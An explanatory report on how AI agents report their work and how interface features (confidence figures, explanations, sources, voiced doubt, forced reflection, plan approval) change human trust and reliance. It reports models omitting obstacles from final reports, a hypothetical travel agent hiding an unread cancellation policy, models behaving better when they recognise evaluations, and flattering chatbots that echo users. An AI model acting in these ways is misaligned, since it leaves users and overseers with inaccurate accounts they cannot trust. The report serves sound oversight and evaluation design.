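OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, which announced the two models in November 2026, describes two tests in which they failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than the earlier GPT-6 Astra did. On most other alignment tests, they did about as well as GPT-6 Astra. The accompanying safety document, *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), covers the problem under the heading "Blocker Deception".

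Suppose the consultant's travel agent can't open a hotel's cancellation policy. It books the room anyway and reports that the trip is arranged. Every word of the report is true, but she will count the booking as a success until she tries to cancel. Whether the omission was deception or a lapse matters to the developers who have to correct it. For her, the remedy is the same in both cases, and the requirement can avoid the question:

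*The agent's final report names every obstacle that stopped or changed part of the task, and says what the agent did instead.*

To test this, a team could give the agent 200 tasks with a planted obstacle, such as a missing file, an expired password or a page that will not load. The agent's reports must mention the obstacle in at least 195 of them. The team should also give it 200 tasks with no obstacle and accept at most ten reports of problems that did not happen. Without this limit, an agent could pass by attaching the same vague warning to every report, and users would soon stop reading it.

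OpenAI says that extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduce the omissions. The requirement should therefore apply to the finished product. A travel company that built its own agent on the same model without those instructions could not assume that the agent would report obstacles equally well. The company could also have ordinary software list every failed action from the agent's log, so that it would not depend entirely on the model's account. The list would miss some obstacles, such as a page that loaded but showed last year's prices, so the agent would still have to report those.

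Tests with planted obstacles may overstate how fully the agent reports obstacles in real bookings, because it may report more when it recognises a test. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the system card, relays OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of recognising when it was being evaluated. The company should therefore also pick, say, 50 finished bookings a month at random and have someone compare each report with the log. If the agent mentions 98 per cent of obstacles in the staged tasks and 80 per cent in real bookings, customers need to know the 80 per cent figure.

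## Which design features change trust and reliance

If the travel company publishes that 80 per cent figure, customers can use it to decide how far to believe the agent's reports. But they may overlook it and go by the reports' confident tone instead. Both the figure and the tone are trustworthiness cues, a term used in *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems* (Liao and Sundar, 2022). Designers add features such as explanations, sources and warnings to supply better cues. In experiments, these features often change how much people trust or rely on a system without making them better at telling good output from bad.

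### Why a cue can raise trust without being true

Liao and Sundar's MATCH model starts from a system's ability, the intentions behind it and the soundness of its process. Users can't see these directly, only the system's output, information about how it works, and the ways they can interact with it.

People may examine these cues carefully or apply a rule of thumb, such as "a system that can explain itself must be capable". Someone who follows that rule will trust a system more after glancing at an explanation, whatever the explanation contains. People tend to use such rules when they lack the knowledge, time or motivation to look closely, so a display that informs experts can still mislead novices.

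Liao and Sundar call a cue warranted if the developer uses it truthfully, it reflects something relevant about the system, and it leads users to an accurate judgement. A true and relevant error rate can still lead users to misjudge the system. In one medical experiment, people followed fewer wrong suggestions when the researchers presented the AI's error rate as a risk of error rather than as accuracy.

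Liao and Sundar recommend "expensive" cues, such as certification or a long record of successful audits, to discourage deception. They borrow the idea from research on animal and human signals, where a signal is reliable if it is too hard to produce for those who lack the quality it indicates.

Suppose the travel company earns £10 per booking and promises customers £200 whenever its agent gets one wrong. If the agent gets 1 per cent wrong, the promise costs an average of £2 per booking. At 10 per cent it costs £20, and the company loses money. Only a company with an accurate agent can afford to keep the promise.

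An expensive cue isn't necessarily evidence that a system deserves trust. Liao and Sundar count an easy-to-use explanation display as more expensive than an accuracy figure, but the display costs about as much to build for a bad system as for a good one. They also count thorough documentation as expensive, though a language model can now draft it in minutes. A better test of a cue is how much more it would cost a company whose system didn't deserve trust.

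### Confidence figures

A confidence figure is an estimate of how likely a particular answer is to be right, so it addresses belief in the system's competence one case at a time. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) reported an early test in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*. Seventy-two people predicted whether Americans in the 1994 census earned more than $50,000 a year. For each of 40 cases, they made a prediction and then chose between their own answer and the AI's.

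In a study by Zhang and colleagues, some participants saw how many times out of ten the AI was right about similar people. When this figure was above 80 per cent, they chose the AI's answer more often than participants who saw no figure. When it was lower, there was little difference. The pattern was the same when people had to hand over the decision without seeing the AI's answer. These choices are reliance, although Zhang and colleagues inferred trust from them and call them trust.

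When Zhang and colleagues showed participants the AI's confidence figures, reliance followed the AI's chances of being right more closely, but final answers were no more accurate. Participants were right 65 per cent of the time on their own and the AI 75 per cent, and the AI was more accurate at every level of confidence. If, for example, the AI is right in 55 per cent of its least certain cases and a person is right in 52 per cent of them, a low confidence figure gives that person a good reason to doubt the AI but no better answer. Zhang and colleagues suggest that confidence figures might improve decisions if the person knew things the AI did not.

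The AI in the census experiment was a statistical model with at most eight inputs. Recent evidence on language models is not clearly better. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared ordinary answers with versions that marked uncertainty by word, by relation or for the whole answer. Confidence in the model's answers hardly differed among the four groups, averaging 3.4 to 3.6 out of 5. Measuring only that confidence would have missed that people who saw uncertainty marked word by word agreed with the model more often, and were more confident in their own answers, than people who saw it marked by relation.

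### Explanations

Designers add explanations so that users can judge whether the reasoning behind an answer is sound. Lee and See call this kind of belief "process". Zhang and colleagues also tested a chart that showed how each fact about a person had moved the AI's prediction. It had no measurable effect on reliance or accuracy, but only nine people saw it, so this is very weak evidence that explanations have no effect. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020), with about 300 participants, found that AI advice slightly raised people's confidence in their decisions, and adding an explanation raised it no further.

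With language models, the larger worry is that explanations persuade people of wrong answers. Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, ran a preregistered experiment with 308 people in the United States. They used questions that most people get wrong, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. An invented assistant called Theta, which was right half the time, gave either the answer alone or the answer with an explanation, links to sources, or both.

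| Theta's response | Agreement when Theta was right | Agreement when Theta was wrong | Rating of the justification when right (1–7) | Rating of the justification when wrong (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 2.58 | 2.81 |
| With explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 5.52 | 5.51 |
| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 4.45 | 3.90 |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 5.99 | 5.44 |

Explanations increased agreement with right and wrong answers alike. The most worrying figures are the ratings in the second row, because people thought the explanations for wrong answers were as good as the explanations for right ones. (With bare answers, people accepted more wrong ones than right ones, probably because the researchers had chosen questions with a tempting wrong answer.)

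Many users also misunderstand chatbots' explanations. Kim and colleagues first watched 16 people use ChatGPT, and nine took its explanations as more or less faithful accounts of how it had reached its answers. But a chatbot's explanation is text that supports an answer, and may have little to do with the process that produced the answer.

Explanations can reduce overreliance if they make an answer easy to check. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations can reduce overreliance on AI systems during decision-making*, propose that people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain. In five studies with 731 people, the difficulty of the task, the difficulty of the explanation and the money at stake all affected how often people followed wrong advice. The researchers suggest that some earlier explanations failed because checking the AI's answer remained too much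 work.

This would explain results that otherwise seem to conflict. In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, full explanations reduced reliance on wrong suggestions among 264 people looking for the shortest path through a network and 210 people correcting spelling and grammar. People can check a proposed path by tracing it or a corrected sentence by rereading it, but they can't tell from a fluent paragraph about the population of Brazil whether the figures are true.

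### Sources and contradictions

Sources did better than explanations in Kim and colleagues' experiment. Sources increased agreement with right answers by about 6 percentage points and reduced agreement with wrong ones by 10. Both features address users' belief in the system's competence, but sources let users test that belief.

However, 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on a link. When Theta was wrong, people gave the right answer 37 per cent of the time if they clicked, 24 per cent if they had links but did not click, and 20 per cent if they had no links. Clicking may not account for the whole difference, because more careful people may click more. The sources were also real and mostly accurate. Links to irrelevant or invented pages would probably make a wrong answer look more credible to anyone who didn't open them.

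In *Catch Me if You Search* (2025), people who could compare a model's output with search results were more confident in their ratings of genuine content than people who had no search results.

Three of Theta's wrong answers came with explanations that contradicted them. One answer was that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but its explanation gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is roughly half. People still agreed with the contradictory answers 70 per cent of the time, compared with 83 per cent for wrong answers with consistent explanations. The comparison is weak because it involves only three questions, which may also have differed from the others in other ways.

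The best choice of features also depends on how often the AI is right. According to the table, adding an explanation to sources gains 6.5 points when Theta is right and loses 8.7 when it is wrong. If *p* is the share of answers the AI gets right, the explanation raises people's overall accuracy when:

6.5 × *p* > 8.7 × (1 − *p*)

This holds for any AI that is right more than 57 per cent of the time. The experiment's answers came from GPT-4o and the search engine Perplexity in mid-2024, and the researchers deliberately requested wrong ones. Today's models make fewer mistakes on questions like these, so explanations would probably do more good than harm if every mistake were equally serious. When a rare mistake could kill a patient, showing only sources may still be better.

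### Voiced doubt

A chatbot can also express its uncertainty in words. A preregistered experiment with 404 Americans tested phrases such as "I'm not sure, but it seems" in answers to difficult medical questions. The answers came from the July 2023 version of Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, and half were wrong. The researchers attached the phrases at random, so wrong answers were no more likely to include them than right ones.

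| | No doubt expressed | "I'm not sure, but…" | "It's unclear, but…" | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer as the AI's | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
| Right answers | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |
| Beliefs about the AI's trustworthiness (1–5) | 3.90 | 3.86 | 4.00 | – |
| Willingness to depend on it (1–5) | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 | – |

When the AI expressed doubt in the first person, people became less willing to depend on it and gave more correct answers, but their beliefs about its trustworthiness stayed about the same. A questionnaire about perceived trustworthiness would have missed these effects. Impersonal phrases of doubt had weaker effects, and no difference between that group and the group that saw no doubt was statistically significant.

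Doubt has a cost when it accompanies a right answer. Within the first-person group, it lowered people's accuracy by 3.0 points when the AI was right and raised it by 8.4 when the AI was wrong. For the impersonal phrases, the loss was 11.7 points and the gain 15.2. If *q* is the share of doubtful-sounding answers that are wrong, voicing doubt helps when:

*q* × gain > (1 − *q*) × loss

By these rough estimates, first-person doubt makes users more accurate if at least 26 per cent of the answers that carry it are wrong, and impersonal doubt does so if at least 43 per cent are wrong. A chatbot that is nearly always right would therefore make its users less accurate by adding "I'm not sure" to every answer.

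The exact phrase an AI system uses to express confidence can greatly affect reliance. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), no one relied on an answer that began "I'm not completely sure, maybe it's", while 52 per cent did after "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96 per cent after "I am certain it's". The effect was much smaller in the medical experiment, where the answers came with supporting text and links.

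A hesitant tone may not help with other kinds of question. In a later experiment with four-option questions, it brought no benefit, and accuracy tended to be slightly lower. The researchers suggest that hesitation can look like honest humility, which makes a wrong answer more persuasive.

### Making people think first

Cognitive forcing functions are interface features meant to change how users think rather than what they believe about the AI. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three of them with 199 people. Participants looked at pictures of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one. One interface made them decide before they saw the AI's advice, another made them wait 30 seconds for it, and the third showed it only if they clicked a button. The researchers compared these with interfaces that showed the advice and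 an explanation immediately.

The simulated AI was right three-quarters of the time. These are the results for identifying the ingredient to replace:

| | No AI | Advice shown at once | Forced to think first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Right answers on all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Trust in the AI's suggestions (1–5) | – | 3.91 | 3.72 |

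Forcing people to think first reduced their reliance on wrong advice but hardly changed their overall accuracy. The table suggests they also became more sceptical of good advice. For the totals to be almost equal, they must have done slightly worse when the AI was right, at about 67 per cent compared with 72.

If the same rates applied to an AI that was right 95 per cent of the time, forcing people to think first would lower their accuracy from about 69 to 65 per cent. The rates might well change with a better AI, but this calculation is a reason not to assume the result holds for current systems.

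The difference in trust was not statistically significant. Participants with higher trust relied more on wrong advice about which ingredient to replace, but not more on correct advice.

Buçinca and colleagues also checked whether the interfaces helped some people more than others. When the AI was wrong, people who enjoy thinking hard improved significantly on the complete task, which included choosing the best replacement (from 2 to 11 per cent), whereas others did not (from 3 to 6). Both groups improved by similar amounts at identifying the ingredient, so the evidence of unequal benefit depends on the harder part of the task, choosing the replacement.

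Later results are mixed. In two experiments where people judged criminal defendants, wrong advice did more harm when people saw it before making their own judgement, which supports the decide-first design. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* tested partial explanations, which were meant to make people think. People who got them followed fewer wrong suggestions than people who got no explanation, but more than people who got a full one. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, describes a test in which 373 people assessed psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Three forcing interventions failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations introduced, especially among people who don't enjoy thinking hard.

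### Approving an agent's plan

AI agents often show users a plan and ask them to approve it. The user must then judge both whether the agent has understood the task and whether its answer is right. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, studied how well people check such plans. They gave 214 people five writing tasks, such as summarising a news article or analysing nearly a thousand words of product reviews. For each task, participants saw a plan and a draft that GPT-4o had written in advance. Three of the plans contained a planted error: a wrong step, a missing step, or irrelevant steps.

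One group had no extra prompt. A second had to identify the assumptions behind at least one step of the plan, a third had to pick the most critical step and consider what would happen if it changed or failed, and a fourth did both. People who only looked for assumptions accepted the fewest faulty drafts, and people who only considered changes accepted the most. Those two groups differed significantly from each other, but neither differed significantly from the group with no prompt. Asking people to think about a plan is therefore not enough to help them catch faulty drafts, and the wrong question may distract them.

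A further analysis, which allowed for differences between people and tasks, appears to contradict the main result. In this analysis, people prompted to look for assumptions had less than half the odds of giving accurate feedback compared with people given no prompt. But it also found that people judged the faulty drafts more accurately than the sound ones, the opposite of what the raw figures show. The researchers may have coded accuracy the wrong way round in this analysis. If so, the assumptions prompt worked better than the main comparison suggests, but the published results aren't enough to tell whether they did.

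Users were poor judges of which prompts worked. They rated the combined exercise as the most helpful, but it did not significantly reduce reliance on faulty drafts.

Ghosh and colleagues also watched 12 people do some of the tasks. Four read the plan first, five concentrated on the draft, and three went back to the plan only when they needed it. Seven did not look at the source material until the AI had produced its plan and draft. A record that they had approved a plan would have been very weak evidence that they had checked it.

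The experiment leaves out two problems that arise with real agents. The drafts always followed the plans, whereas an agent can depart from a good plan. Participants also saw the finished draft, but someone who approves a plan in advance sees only the plan. The consultant might approve "book a refundable hotel near the client" and still get a room with a £90 cancellation fee. A second approval step just before payment would let her check the price and cancellation terms.

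### Human-like manner, flattery and apology

Designers usually give a system a human-like voice, face or manner to make it seem well-meaning, but the effects on trust vary. Shang and colleagues found that warm replies made people trust a chatbot that seemed incompetent more, while *CompanionSim* found that companion-like behaviour lowered trust. Neither result shows that people became better at recognising mistakes.

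In the medical experiment, having the AI express doubt in the first person improved people's accuracy, while their ratings of its human-likeness hardly changed. But if the first person strengthens expressions of doubt, it may also strengthen unjustified expressions of confidence, so designers should be more cautious about "I'm certain" than about "I'm not sure".

Flattery can affect beliefs about both goodwill and competence. Cheng and colleagues found in 2025 that users tend to trust AI answers more when they are more accommodating. Liao and Sundar describe a rule of thumb that would produce this effect, in which people treat an AI's agreement with their judgement as a sign that it is competent.

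How well users can judge an AI by how often it agrees with them depends on their own accuracy. On yes-or-no questions, a user who guesses will agree with any independent AI about half the time, whether it is right 60 or 90 per cent of the time, so agreement is no evidence of its accuracy. If their mistakes are unrelated to the AI's, an expert who is right 90 per cent of the time would agree with the better AI on 82 per cent of questions and with the worse one on 58 per cent. The expert can therefore learn something from agreement, but not from a chatbot that adopts whatever view the user expresses. Such a chatbot would always seem right to its user while being no more accurate than they are.

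A team can test for this by asking the chatbot the same question twice, once with the user leaning towards the right answer and once towards a wrong one. It is less clear how to protect users. *AI Watchdog* notes that its researchers knew of no study testing whether forced reflection protects users against manipulation in longer conversations.

After a mistake, a system can apologise, explain what went wrong, or both. An apology addresses users' beliefs about the system's integrity and goodwill. It is an easily faked cue in Liao and Sundar's sense, because a chatbot that will repeat the mistake can apologise just as well as one that won't. If an apology alone restored users' trust, that trust would no longer reflect how the system performs.

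An explanation of the mistake can be more useful if it describes when the mistake is likely to happen again. In Lee and Moray's simulated plant, operators' trust stopped falling once they understood a permanent fault and could work around it. If the consultant's agent reported that it had misread a date because the hotel's site put the month first, she could check dates on similar sites and keep trusting it elsewhere. But the explanation has to be true, and a fluent false one might reassure her just as much. The company could support its explanation with a refund or a test showing that the agent now reads such dates correctly.

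The table summarises the evidence. "Correct reliance" means accepting right output and rejecting wrong output.

| Feature | Belief addressed | Effect on trust | Effect on correct reliance | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence figure | Competence in this case | Little change in stated confidence in a language model | Reliance matches the AI's confidence better, but decisions are no more accurate | Moderate; the main experiment used a simple model, and newer displays for language models have different effects |
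| Explanation | Soundness of the process | Users are more confident and rate answers higher | More acceptance of right and wrong answers, unless the explanation makes checking easy | Fairly strong; several experiments, including one with 2024 language models |
| Sources | Competence, with a means of checking | Users are more confident and rate answers higher | More acceptance of right answers and less of wrong ones | Moderate; one large experiment with mostly accurate sources |
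| Visible contradiction | Competence in this case | Lower ratings of the justification | Less acceptance of wrong answers | Weak; only three questions |
| Voiced doubt | Competence in this case | Less willingness to depend on the AI, but similar beliefs about it | Better when the AI is wrong, slightly worse when it is right | Mixed; one large experiment with a 2023 system, and a later one that found no benefit |
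| Thinking before seeing advice | None; it aims at the user's effort | Slightly lower, but not significantly | Less acceptance of wrong advice, with no overall gain in accuracy | Mixed; the main experiment used a simulated AI, and later tests disagree |
| Prompts for checking an agent's plan | That the agent has understood the task | Not established | Depends on the prompt; no clear gain over having none | Weak; one experiment, with an unresolved contradiction in its analysis |
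| Human-like manner | Goodwill | Higher in some experiments and lower in others | No demonstrated improvement | Mixed for trust, weak for reliance |
| Flattery | Goodwill and competence | Tends to rise | Probably worse, especially for novices | Moderate for trust; the effect on reliance is mainly an inference |
| Apology or explanation after an error | Integrity for an apology, competence for an explanation | May recover if users understand the fault | An accurate explanation could help users decide what to check | Indirect; based on a simulated plant from 1992 |
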